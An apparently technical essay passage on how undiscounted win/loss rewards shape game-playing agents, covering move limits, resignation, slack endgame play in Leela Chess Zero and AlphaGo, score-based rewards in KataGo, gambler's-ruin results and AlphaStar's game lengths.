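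Straka and colleagues stopped any training game that reached 2,048 turns and gave both players a reward of 0. Their self-play games averaged about 730 turns, well below the cap. Sokota and colleagues capped Stratego games at 4,000 moves as a precaution, but games almost never reached that limit.

A cap on game length can distort play even with γ = 1, because it makes time matter near the limit. Suppose a slow plan would win 80% of games if given time to finish, but the cap would stop half of them first. The plan's value drops from 0.6 to 0.3. An immediate attack that wins 70% of games is worth 0.4, so the agent should now attack. Its opponent has a reason to stall, since reaching the cap turns a likely loss into a 0. Unlike a discount, which would affect choices throughout the game, a distant cap matters only in games that might reach it.

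If a game has a move limit, the agent has to know how close it is, because otherwise two positions that look identical could have different values. Straka and colleagues therefore give their network the turn number. In chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues give MuZero the last 100 board positions, compared with 8 in Go and shogi, so that it can predict draws correctly.

Draw rules push an agent to make progress more than a distant cap does. On the site where Ataraxos played Niemeijer, a game is drawn after 200 moves without a battle between pieces. Sokota and colleagues trained the agent with a limit of 100 and found that this made it stronger even under the 200-move rule. They suggest that the shorter limit may have discouraged dawdling and so improved the training data, though they don't isolate the cause. The stricter rule could have taught the agent to abandon a sound plan that needed 150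 moves without a battle. They reduced this risk by giving the network the fraction of the limit already used as an input. After 80 such moves, the input was 0.8 in training but only 0.4 in the match.

I find this result the most interesting. Time pressure made the agent better at winning, which someone might hope to achieve with a discount, but Sokota and colleagues did it without giving the agent a larger reward for an early win.

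Resigning saves time in games that one side has almost certainly lost. A program might resign whenever its estimated chance of winning falls below 5%. With γ = 1, this corresponds to a value below −0.9. With γ = 0.997, a certain loss 300 moves away has a value of −0.41, which converts to a 30% chance of winning, so the program would play on. It wouldn't resign even a completely lost game until about 35 moves before the end.

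Resigning during training can reinforce the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly evaluates a position as lost and resigns, the game counts as a loss, and the network is then trained to predict a loss from that position. A developer can check for this by playing a sample of these games to the end and counting how many the side that would have resigned wins or draws.

Developers can also play long games in full and skip most of the learning from them. Straka and colleagues observe that many positions in their data came from games that were already decided, where the choice of move made almost no difference to the result. They ranked moves by how much better or worse each one turned out than expected, then trained on only the top quarter. A round of training took about 9 seconds instead of 20. In a comparison lasting 24 hours, runs that kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the moves finished 150 to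 250 Elo points above runs that kept everything. (On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%.)

### The case for paying for more than the result

A reward that arrives only at the end of a game is hard to learn from. In Generals.io, an untrained agent that moves at random rarely finds the opponent's base, so it almost never wins. Straka and colleagues addressed this by starting with the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart and moving them farther apart in stages, until they were 17 to 28 cells apart. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random.

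Straka and colleagues also tested *reward shaping*, which adds rewards during the game. After 24 hours of training, shaped agents led unshaped ones by 150 Elo points on average. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, and the best unshaped agent had overtaken two of the four shaped ones. They trained the final agent without shaping, on about ten times as much data as this experiment used. They expect the advantage of shaping to keep shrinking with more training, but they didn't extend the comparison to test this.

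These results are evidence that sparse rewards make learning harder. Not all of that difficulty comes from setting γ = 1, since a discount would shrink a distant win even further. Leaving out the discount does separately make the learning signal noisier, because the result of a long game depends on everything that happens after the move the agent is trying to evaluate.

The other objection is that people want more from a game program than wins in rated matches. Someone practising against it after work might prefer an opponent that finishes quickly once it is winning, even if it occasionally loses a game by doing so. At half a second per turn, a 730-turn game of Generals.io takes about six minutes, and one that reaches the training cap takes seventeen. Game length matters to this user, so the argument that γ = 1 reflects the true goal no longer works. The designer would have to decide how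 strongly to discourage long games, perhaps with a small step penalty or a discount factor just below 1.

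## How does an undiscounted agent play once the result is hardly in doubt?

An agent with γ = 1 and a win/loss reward often plays carelessly once a game is nearly won or lost. It may shuffle its pieces or give away material or points it could have kept. The reward neither encourages nor discourages such moves as long as they barely change the chance of winning.

### When almost every move wins

Suppose that in the middle of a game, one move wins 60% of the time and another 55%, with no draws. Their values are 0.20 and 0.10. Later, when the agent is a queen ahead, its best move wins 99.8% of the time and a careless one 99.6%, so their values are 0.996 and 0.992.

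A network's estimates are never exact. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the agent will almost never pick the worse middle-game move, but in the won position it will pick the careless move about 39% of the time.

One slip lowers the chance of winning by only a fifth of a percentage point. The agent also tends to play carefully again once its chance of winning has dropped to, say, 90%, because good and bad moves then usually differ noticeably. The danger is a position where the chance drops suddenly. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports that slack moves by agents like AlphaZero occasionally lose an advantage and change the result.

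Searching ahead doesn't necessarily help. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), a paper about the Go program KataGo, points out that when all moves have the same value, the search formula in AlphaZero-style programs visits each move roughly in proportion to the probability the policy network already gave it. A pointless rook move with a policy probability of 0.5 then gets about five times as many visits as a mating move with a probability of 0.1. These programs usually play the most-visited move and train the policy to match the visit counts, so an agent can keep making pointless moves even after a lot of training.

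### The agent that could win and never does

In the extreme case, the agent has only two actions. At every step, it can *finish*, which wins immediately, or *wait*, which changes nothing. There is no opponent and no move limit.

With γ = 1, finishing is worth 1, and so is waiting, because the agent can still finish at the next step. An agent that knows both values exactly and picks any action with the highest value can therefore wait at every step. If it does, it never wins and its return is 0.

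The values are correct, but they describe what the agent could still achieve by playing well from the next step onward, not what it will get if it keeps waiting. Like the robot in the maze, an agent that finishes with a probability of 1% at each step is certain to win eventually, after 100 steps on average, so training gives it no incentive to raise that probability.

Several changes break the tie:

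- **A discount.** Waiting one step lowers the best possible return from 1 to γ, so finishing is better by 1 − γ.
- **A step penalty.** If each step costs c, finishing is better by c.
- **A move limit.** If the episode ends with a reward of 0 after N steps, the agent has to finish by step N. At every earlier step, finishing and waiting are still tied.
- **Risk.** If each wait carries a chance ε of turning the win into a loss, waiting once lowers the return by 2ε. An undiscounted agent already has a reason to avoid this kind of delay.

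Discounting breaks the tie in theory, but the difference might be too small for a network to detect. With γ = 0.999, wasting one step lowers the return by 0.001, a tenth of the estimation error in the queen-up example. Wasting 50 steps lowers it by 0.049, which is much easier to detect.

Schmidt and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in trained agents. They used the "opposition game", in which two chess kings start at opposite ends of a small board. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king. On the 3×9 board, the game is a draw after 180 *plies* (single moves by either player). In one position, one move wins in 11 plies, another wins in 15, and all the others lose.

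In one experiment, some agents learned from the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and were tested against a perfect player after every round of training. They took a long time to unlearn moves that win in theory but delay the end until the game times out, which shows up as a plateau in their learning curves. Even at the end of training, they didn't resist as long as they could in lost positions.

Training through self-play may explain why the agent kept delaying its wins. A weak opponent often blunders before the game reaches its length limit, so the agent can delay and still win, whereas a perfect opponent never blunders.

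### Samuel's sense of direction

Programmers ran into this problem long before neural networks could play board games well. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that stored the positions it encountered with their scores and looked them up in later games. Samuel gives the example of two kings against one, which is nearly always a win. Once the program has stored all these positions as wins, every path it examines leads to a win, even though only one first move may lead there directly.

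Samuel solved this by giving the program a "sense of direction". Each time it carried a score back one ply, it slightly reduced the score's size. If a win scores 100 and each ply takes off 1, a win 5 plies away scores 95 and one 15 plies away scores 85, so the program takes the shorter path. Losses at the same distances score −95 and −85, so a losing program delays, as it would under a discount.

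A step penalty would affect the loser differently, because each extra step reduces the total reward, whoever is winning. A player certain to lose would then do best to lose quickly.

Samuel's method can make a program win less often, as a discount can, unless the reduction is small enough only to break ties. For his program, leaving the method out was a greater risk than using it. Samuel doesn't report a separate measurement of the method's effect on playing strength, but he writes that several early attempts at learning failed because they didn't handle the sense of direction properly.

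### Chess endings that Leela had already won

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, became notorious for how it played won endings. In the forum post *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, Brausch, who developed another chess engine, describes how version 0.24.1 dominated the engine Stockfish 11 in the middle game. In winning endings, though, it sacrificed pieces for nothing and played properly only when the fifty-move rule became a threat.

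Under that rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The two-action example predicts that an agent facing such a move limit has no reason to hurry until the limit is close, and Brausch's description matches that prediction. A program with plenty of extra material can also delay for a long time, because a pawn move or a sacrifice that the opponent accepts restarts the count.

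Leela doesn't seem to have lost many points because of this. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, a discussion among Leela's users, Kappe (2020) called Leela's endgame results "quite good" and the games "just ugly". These are users' impressions rather than measurements.

#### Tables that know the result but not the way

An *endgame table* stores the outcome of every position with only a few pieces on the board, assuming perfect play. If it stores only win, draw or loss, it creates the same tie as the two-action example. With a king and queen against a lone king, every move that keeps the queen safe and avoids stalemate is marked a win, including moves that just shuffle a piece back and forth.

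A table that stores the *distance to mate* breaks the tie. If a position is mate in 10, at least one move leads to mate in 9 or fewer, however the opponent replies. A program that always plays such a move will eventually deliver checkmate.

In *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), Leela's developers describe how it played when it could look up results in its tables but not distances. With a 99% chance of winning and seven pieces on the board, Leela could give up material to reach a six-piece position that the table listed as won, which counted as 100%. It then had to find the win without the table's help, which could be very hard, and the game sometimes ended in a draw or a loss.

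In this case the search correctly ranked 100% above 99%, but the 100% held only with perfect play, and Leela didn't play perfectly. The developers say the tables still made Leela stronger on average.

Distance to mate can also conflict with the fifty-move rule. Builders of these tables have commonly ignored the rule, so the shortest mate may include more than 50 moves in a row without a capture or pawn move. The opponent can then claim a draw, even if a slower route with a pawn move would have won.

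Another kind of table stores the distance to the next capture or pawn move that preserves the result. This distance is what matters for the fifty-move rule, but minimizing it doesn't always give the shortest mate. Leela now has an option, off by default, that restricts it to the winning moves with the shortest such distance. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes this play as faster but not necessarily optimal. Because the option chooses only among moves that the table lists as winning, it shouldn't cause Leela to miss wins in positions that the tables cover.

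#### Predicting the moves left

Tables cover only positions with a few pieces, so Leela's developers also changed the network. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (May 2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an additional output that predicts how much of the game remains. *Road to Perfection* (Haque et al., 2021) describes this output as the number of plies remaining. The developers hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins, and that using it in training games would teach the network itself to shuffle less.

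The reward is still the result of the game. During the search, Leela adds a small bonus to moves that shorten a win or lengthen a loss. By default this applies only when the value is above 0.80 or below −0.80. The largest bonus is 0.03, which the program then adjusts according to the value of the position. At a value of 0.9, the adjustment is

1.65 × 0.9 − 0.65 × 0.9² = 0.96

so the largest bonus comes to about 0.029. On a scale from −1 to +1, that equals about 1.4 percentage points of expected score. The bonus can therefore cost wins, because a quick line can beat a slightly safer slow one, but the cap keeps that sacrifice small. In a close game the bonus is switched off.

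Leela Chess Zero's developers chose a stronger setting for the final of season 21 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, with a cap of 0.1 and a slope of 0.0088 per unit of predicted length. Before any adjustment for the position's value, a move that reduced the predicted length by about 11 units would receive the full bonus.

The release announcement gives no measured change in strength. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Richardson (2021) says the output doesn't appear to make Leela stronger but does reduce its "trolling" in endgames. That is one user's judgement, and a user could easily miss an effect of a few Elo points.

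Another option is to stop the game early without changing the agent. A contributor to the forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* suggests that anyone who wants to save computing time can declare the game won at some point. This gives the wrong result only if the program would have failed to convert its advantage or the organiser misjudges the position, but no one sees whether the program can finish the game.

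### Points given away in Go

In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned to maximise its chance of winning, gave up points at the end of games it was winning. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) says this happened because the reward is the same for every winning final position, and cites moves 210 and 214 of one of AlphaGo's games as an example.

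Giving up points can be sensible when only the result counts. A move that wins by 2 points 99% of the time is then better than one that wins by 12 points 97% of the time. Wu notes that strong players in many strategy games choose simpler options when they are winning. To call a lost point a mistake by AlphaGo's own standard, you would need to show that it lowered the chance of winning.

AlphaGo also played strangely when it was losing. In the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it misjudged Lee's 78th move. After its estimated chance of winning fell sharply, it made several threats that any strong player would answer and that only damaged its own position. The win/loss reward may explain these moves. If every sound move almost certainly loses, a crude threat can look slightly better because it wins in the rare case that the opponent ignores it, and the points it loses don't affect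 the return. But the same moves could come from errors in the search or the network, and one game isn't enough to tell which.

#### Training on the score instead

Rewarding the margin of victory, an obvious remedy, can lead an agent to accept a lower chance of winning. Suppose a safe move wins by 2.5 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 2.5, while an aggressive move wins by 20.5 points 55% of the time and otherwise loses by 15.5. The average margins are 2.25 points for the safe move and 4.3 for the aggressive one. An agent that maximises its average score would choose the aggressive move, even though it is 40 percentage points less likely to win.

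Pasqualini and colleagues tested this approach by training Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, on a 9×9 board to predict the final score difference instead of the winner. Each training cycle produced 2,000 self-play games. A new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 test games, so selection still depended on winning. They had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a replacement, and reached that point after 1.4 million games.

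They compared it with SAI, their own program, which learns from wins and losses on the same board size. After a similar number of training games, the score-trained program was about 1,500 Elo points weaker. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 5,600 against the strongest SAI, though this figure is extrapolated from matches between closer opponents. In direct matches, it won 48% of games against a version of SAI rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500.

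It also lost 14 of its 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, despite having a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions, it sometimes played so aggressively to increase its margin that it lost, and it seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result.

This is strong evidence against using the raw score as the reward in this training method, but it comes from a single run on a small board. The researchers also changed the network size and learning rate by hand during training, so some of the gap might come from those changes.

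The opposite happened in Carcassonne, a board game in which players score points by placing tiles. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two versions of a tree-search program, both limited to 400 simulations. One version received a reward of +1, 0 or −1, and the other received the difference in scores. The score version won 48 games and lost 2 when it moved second, and won 45 and lost 4 when it moved first.

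So maximising the margin can help a program win. With only 400 simulations, a win/loss reward may not separate good moves from slightly better ones, while the score gives a finer signal. Whether this benefit outweighs the risks a program may take to increase its margin probably depends on how closely larger margins correlate with safer wins in that game.

#### KataGo's compromise

Go programmers had already tried rewarding both wins and points. Sheppard (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a mailing-list discussion of Wu's work, recalls that older programs did better when rewarded for wins than for points, but that a program that ignores points sometimes loses games unnecessarily. One fix was to base 90% of the reward on the result and 10% on a curve that rises with the margin and then levels off. If the curve runs from 0 to 1 and a narrow win scores about 0.5 on it, turning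 a certain narrow win into a huge one adds at most 0.05 to the reward, the same as raising the chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points.

KataGo uses a similar idea. Its search maximises the sum of +1 or −1 for the result and a score term:

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The constant c started at 0.5, and Wu lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

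The arctan curve is steep near x₀ and flat far away from it, so likely small gains count for more than unlikely huge ones. Moving x₀ before every search keeps the curve steep around the current expected score. If KataGo were 60 points ahead on a 19×19 board and x₀ stayed at 0, another point would count for about an eleventh as much as it would with x₀ at 60.

With c = 0.4 on a 19×19 board, a certain gain of 5 points above the expected margin adds 0.066 to the score term, which is equivalent to 3.3 percentage points of winning chance. A certain gain of 50 points is equivalent to about 15 percentage points. The score term can therefore reduce how often KataGo wins, and by more than Leela's default length bonus allows. Wu included it to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which one side starts with an advantage.

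The score term's effect on strength is hard to separate from that of KataGo's other improvements. In Jane Street's blog post *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu writes that making score a secondary objective sped up learning, as far as he had been able to test, but he gives no figure for its effect alone. The KataGo paper reports that when the network wasn't trained to predict the score and who would own each point on the board, its rating was 190 Elo lower after about two days of training. But a network can predict the score without the search trying to increase it, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the score term.

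KataGo also has a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score, which slightly speeds up the end of the game. It doesn't resign during training. Instead, once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, the program searches less and records fewer of the positions. This saves computation on decided games while still training the network on how they end.

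### Ranking wins by their length

All these bonuses require someone to choose how much speed or margin is worth. Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid that choice by using only a ranking of outcomes. In the opposition game, a fast win ranks above a slow one, any win ranks above a draw, and a slow loss ranks above a fast one. After each game, a side's reward is 2f − 1, on a scale from −1 to +1, where f is the fraction of recent training games with a worse outcome for that side.

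These rewards change as the agent improves, so the network can't simply learn to predict them. Instead, it predicts the chances of a win, draw and loss, and the number of plies left if the agent wins and if it loses. The program then converts those predictions into a value using the latest ranking.

The researchers compared this with the plain win/loss reward and with a hand-tuned one that fell steadily from 1 for an instant win to 0 at the time limit. Under the hand-tuned reward, a win in 11 plies was worth 0.94 and a win in 15 was worth 0.92. Agents trained on it soon played perfectly, but they had an advantage because the researchers graded every agent with the same formula. The ranking agent needed extra time at the start because it had no earlier games to compare with and played at random, but it learned quickly after that.

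The ranking still puts a price on speed, even though nobody chooses it. Suppose the recent games contain 70 wins and 30 losses for one side, all of different lengths. Schmidt and colleagues also tested a version with a bonus for winning, which makes a better finish within the same result count for only half as much as a better result. Their formulas give these rewards:

| Reward | Fastest win | Slowest win | Longest loss | Quickest loss |
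|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win/loss | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ranking | 1 | −0.39 | −0.41 | −1 |
| Ranking with winning bonus | 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.56 | −0.85 |

Under the plain ranking, the slowest win is hardly better than the longest loss. An agent certain of the slowest win would give it up for a 31% chance of the fastest one, even if failure meant the quickest loss. The winning bonus raises the required chance to about 54%, and with the win/loss reward the agent would never take the gamble.

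The opposition game wasn't a good test of this danger. It involves no chance, so a perfect player who can win quickly can do so without risk. The winning bonus made the agent learn faster at first, but the agent then got stuck for a while before reaching perfect play. Schmidt and colleagues left more complex games, where a fast win is more likely to be risky, for later work.

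## Do undiscounted agents choose longer games?

Asked in 2019 about AlphaStar's reward function, Oriol Vinyals, who led the team with David Silver, said that most of the agents learned from wins and losses, "without discount (i.e., they don't care to play long games)". In everyday English, the words in brackets could mean that the agents dislike long games. The remark makes sense if it means that they don't mind them, because an undiscounted win/loss reward gives agents no reason to avoid long games or to seek them.

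An undiscounted agent with win/loss rewards chooses a longer game when that raises its chance of winning, so its choice depends on whether extra time helps it in that particular game.

### When extra rounds help the stronger player

Suppose Ada and Ben play a match of n rounds, where n is odd and whoever wins more rounds wins the match. They play every round, and Ada wins each one with probability 0.52, whatever happened before. Her chance of winning the match is the chance of winning more than half the rounds:

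P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.52^k × 0.48^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k rounds she wins. The table gives her expected return for three match lengths. Rewards are +1 and −1, and each round counts as one step. Ben's returns are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| Rounds | Ada wins the match | Ada's return, γ = 1 | Ada's return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
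| 1 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| 101 | 66% | 0.31 | 0.113 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.79 | 0.00003 |

A longer game helps Ada because her average lead grows faster than the random variation around it. After 101 rounds she leads by 4 on average, but the lead has a standard deviation of 10, so Ben often comes out ahead. After 1,001 rounds her average lead is 40, with a standard deviation of only 32.

Without a discount, Ada, the stronger player, wants the longest match because more rounds make an upset less likely. Ben wants the shortest match for the same reason. Both care about length only because it affects their chances of winning.

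With γ = 0.99, Ada prefers 101 rounds to either alternative. If she could pick any length, she would pick about 50, because her undiscounted return grows roughly as √n while her edge is small, and √n × γ^n peaks at about half the effective horizon. Ben now prefers 1,001 rounds. He loses 90% of those matches, but the loss comes so late that discounting shrinks it to almost nothing, which gives him a reason to delay that the undiscounted Ben doesn't have.

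The example assumes that Ada has the same edge in every round, but many real players are better at some stages of a game than at others. Suppose an agent wins each of the first 51 rounds with probability 0.55 and each later round with probability 0.45. It wins 76% of 51-round matches, 50% of 101-round matches and 0.2% of 1,001-round matches. With γ = 1, it would choose 51 rounds over the longer matches. Someone watching might think the agent was impatient, but it would be choosing the shorter match to avoid the later rounds, which it plays badly.

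### Bold and timid gamblers

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a more general version of this result for gamblers. In their game, *red-and-black*, a gambler makes even-money bets that each win with the same probability w, and stops on reaching a target or going broke. The gambler chooses the stakes, and smaller stakes usually mean a longer game. *Bold play* means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. *Timid play* means always betting the minimum.

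*How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) summarises the result for a gambler who has no time limit and wants only to maximise the chance of reaching the target. Bold play is optimal if w is at most 1/2, and timid play if w is at least 1/2.

The difference can be enormous. Take a gambler with 50 units who wants 100:

| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play reaches the target | Timid play (1 unit per bet) reaches the target |
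|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 48% | 1.8% |
| 0.52 | 52% | 98.2% |

Bold play takes one bet here, and timid play takes about 1,200 on average. An undiscounted gambler will therefore choose the long game if the odds are favourable and the short one if they are unfavourable.

According to *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Dubins later showed that bold play can fail to be optimal if w stays below 1/2 but varies with the gambler's fortune. Bold play remains optimal if each bet is limited to one third of the target, one quarter, one fifth and so on, but under other limits another strategy can be better.

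In the two-person version, the opponent also chooses stakes, and both players start with part of a fixed pot and try to win all of it. *New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game* (2018) describes an earlier result in which bold play is best for a disadvantaged player against a timid opponent, if the win probabilities satisfy a convexity condition. In StarCraft, the odds of a fight depend on the armies, the terrain and the players' skill, so none of these theorems applies directly. They support the direction of the argument about Ada and Ben, but can't be used to predict how long a StarCraft agent's games should be.

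A deadline for reaching the target changes the best strategy for a gambler with favourable odds. Timid play may then take too long, and Ekhad and Zeilberger call bold play "way too risky". One of their compromises is to bet a fraction of the current capital and switch to bold play once the capital passes a chosen share of the target.

A discount creates time pressure even when there is no deadline. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1, going broke is worth 0, and γ = 0.999 per bet. For the gambler with w = 0.52, timid play is then worth 0.37 and bold play 0.52, so the gambler plays boldly, even though bold play succeeds 52% of the time and timid play 98%. If going broke were worth −1, timid play would be worth 0.36 and bold play 0.04, and the gambler would play timidly. Here too, the effect of the discount depends on how the designer scores a loss.

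*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* also reports a result by Klugman that bold play remains optimal in red-and-black with unfavourable odds and a discount, though this fails for some other kinds of bet. The result is consistent with Ben's preference for 1,001 rounds because the rewards differ. Ben gets −1 for losing, so he gains by postponing the loss, while a gambler rewarded only for reaching the target gains nothing by going broke later.

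### AlphaStar's ten-minute games

Given its reward, AlphaStar should play games of whatever length gives it the best chance of winning. Vinyals and colleagues put a typical game at about ten minutes. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the program, says that StarCraft II games can last up to an hour. So AlphaStar didn't usually stretch games toward an hour, as an agent that valued length for its own sake might. But we can't tell whether it hurried either, since there is no discounted AlphaStar to compare it with.

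The changes during training are more informative. DeepMind reports that early agents favoured "cheesy" strategies, quick surprise attacks that tend to fail if the opponent is ready for them. Later agents abandoned these for other plans, such as building extra workers to strengthen their economy, plausibly because the rushes stopped winning once opponents learned to defend against them. If so, the agents accepted slower plans when those plans won more often, as we would expect if they were indifferent to game length. DeepMind doesn't report how game length changed during training, so this is an inference from the strategies.

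#### What MaNa saw

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0, using a different agent in each game. Its aggressive play from the start struck several viewers. One suggested that constant attacks let it set the pace and limit what its opponent could do.

MaNa said AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept an economy that would let it continue, so its early aggression may not reflect a preference for short games. He had expected all-or-nothing attacks, which human opponents often make, so he defended too heavily and neglected his own economy.

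This is a sensible way to play if only the result matters. It makes sense to launch an attack that might win now, but not to weaken a later position just to finish sooner. But many strong players who never think about γ would play the same way, so this is weak evidence about the discount.

MaNa mainly criticized AlphaStar for being reluctant to "tech up", meaning to invest in the technology needed for more advanced units. It built almost nothing but basic units. That was enough to win all five games but not a later exhibition game, which MaNa won.

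The exhibition agent started well and at one point had three bases to MaNa's two. MaNa then used a flying transport to threaten the agent's base, and the agent kept pulling its army back to respond. One viewer thought the agent had no further plan after about nine minutes, when it should have been upgrading its army. MaNa used the time to build a stronger force, then attacked.

The agent may have played badly because it had no plan for a long game, but γ = 1 wouldn't explain that, because a win at minute 20 was worth as much to it as a win at minute 8. A lack of practice might explain it. If most training games end after about ten minutes, the agent gets relatively little training on later positions. An agent that plays those positions badly has a reason to finish early, like the agent whose edge disappeared after 51 rounds, and finishing early would then give it even less late-game practice.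 This is a guess, and there are other explanations. The agent had trained for only seven days and, unlike the agents in the first five games, could see only the part of the map its camera showed. Silver said it was hard to know whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training, different opponents or something else.

#### Other reasons for AlphaStar's pace

Even a much larger set of games wouldn't isolate the effect of the discount, because several other parts of AlphaStar's training also affected how long its games lasted.

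The most important confounding factor is probably imitation. Vinyals and colleagues first trained the published version of AlphaStar to copy moves from 971,000 human games. They then penalized it for straying from human-like play and rewarded it for following human strategies, which kept it close to what it had copied. An agent trained this way will tend to attack and expand when humans do, whatever its discount.

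In a simplified setup with one map and one matchup, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for an agent trained without any human data. The game's built-in "very easy" bot rated 418 on the same scale.

Another reason for using human games, Vinyals said, was that imitation had so far been the only way to stop agents from being drawn to early attacks, such as sending all their workers to fight at the start. Without human guidance, learning from wins and losses tended to lead the agents toward very short games. This is the best evidence in the AlphaStar record against the idea that γ = 1 produces long games. But short games weren't necessarily the best choice. Early in training, a rush is easy to discover and the opponent hasn't learned to stop it, so the agent can get stuck rushing before it learns anything slower.

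Agents for Generals.io show the same split. Straka and colleagues report that the developers of an earlier agent, zero v3, found that self-play without extra rewards led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. A version with reward shaping beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of games. Straka and colleagues also trained their own agent on the win/loss reward alone, but it became superhuman and played long games. The win/loss reward doesn't determine how long games last, and the rest of the training process strongly influences their length.

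AlphaStar's incentive to prolong games also depended on its opponents. If Ada and Ben were equally good, each would win 50% of matches at any length, so neither would gain by changing n. Vinyals and colleagues had their main agents play at least 35% of their training games against current agents, including themselves. Half of the games were against past players, with more games against those the agent found hardest to beat. Training therefore gave less weight to weak opponents, against whom a longer match would most clearly help. An agent could still learn to prolong games that suited its skills, but it had less reason to prolong games in general.

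An agent also has less reason to wait for advanced units if it controls basic ones well enough to win fights with them. MaNa considered unit control AlphaStar's greatest strength and said that it won whenever the two sides had similar numbers of units. DeepMind reports that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute against MaNa's 390, but its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than his. The limits on the early version allowed up to 50 actions in five seconds.

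The published AlphaStar had a stricter limit of 22 distinct actions in five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues found that loosening this limit made agents weaker. They suggest that agents with more actions may refine their control of units instead of learning a wider range of strategies. A similar effect, unrelated to discounting, could have contributed to the early version's reluctance to tech up.

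### The agent with a bonus for disruptors

A few of AlphaStar's agents had rewards for something other than winning. Vinyals gave the example of an agent that received 1 for an ordinary win and 2 for a win in which it built at least one disruptor, an advanced unit.

Suppose this agent wins 70% of games without building a disruptor, and a loss is worth −1. Its expected return is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it builds one and wins with probability p, its expected return is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Building the disruptor is better whenever p is above 47%, so the agent would give up as many as 23 wins in every hundred games to build one, while an agent with the ordinary win/loss reward wouldn't give up any.

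This is a real preference for something besides winning, and it can also make games longer, because a player has to build several other things before it can build a disruptor. Suppose the agent could win immediately with certainty, for a return of 1. If it waited to build a disruptor, its chance of winning would fall to 90%, but its expected return would rise to 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, so it would wait despite the higher chance of losing.

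An agent with this bonus still wouldn't value length itself, because it would gain nothing from prolonging the game once it had built one disruptor. The bonus also applies to only one disruptor per game, so it can't directly explain why an agent would build many. One viewer counted 18 in one of the matches against professionals. If that agent had the bonus, it must have built the other 17 because they seemed useful for winning or out of a habit acquired in training.

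### The missing experiment

One could settle the question by training two copies of a game-playing agent that differ only in γ and comparing how long their games last. No published experiment appears to have done this for a competitive game.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a program trained for 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. To encourage the program to convert winning positions sooner, Braun multiplied values in its search by 0.99 for each ply and weakened the training signal from distant results. He didn't measure the separate effect of these changes and describes their benefit as unresolved, so the project doesn't establish whether undiscounted agents choose longer games.

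The closest direct test comes from *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models to complete multi-turn tasks, such as changing the alarms on a simulated phone. An automatic checker determined whether the model had succeeded. *ProCredit* ran the same training method three times with γ = 0.95 and three times with γ = 1.

With γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful attempt gets 0.63 of the credit for the final success if the attempt lasts 10 turns, but only 0.38 if it lasts 20. Shorter successes receive more credit, so the models learned to use fewer turns. Ma and colleagues compared the lengths of these models' attempts with those of models trained by GRPO, a standard undiscounted method that gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

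| Model size (parameters) | Length with γ = 0.95, compared with GRPO | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 9% shorter | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 20% shorter | 68.2% | 78.2% |

With γ = 1, attempt lengths stayed close to GRPO's. Removing the discount removed the pressure to be brief, but it didn't lead to longer attempts. The discounted models lost most of their accuracy on medium and hard tasks, where Ma and colleagues say the discount had cut necessary steps.

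That is the pattern expected from the mathematics, but using a phone involves no opponent who might stall. In a game with rewards of +1 and −1, discounting gives the winning side a reason to hurry and the losing side a reason to stall, so the average game could get shorter or longer depending on which side has more control over when it ends. Ma and colleagues also gave discounted rewards for partial progress, so even their comparison doesn't test a reward for success alone.

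A better test for games would use fixed opponents, so that only one player's incentives changed, and would start from positions where the agents had similar chances of winning. It would also need to report the lengths of wins and losses separately, because averaging them could hide opposite effects.

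## What makes an agent prolong an episode on purpose?

Unlike an undiscounted win/loss reward, some rewards make a longer episode worth more in itself, and designers sometimes add them without meaning to.

### Rewards and penalties per step

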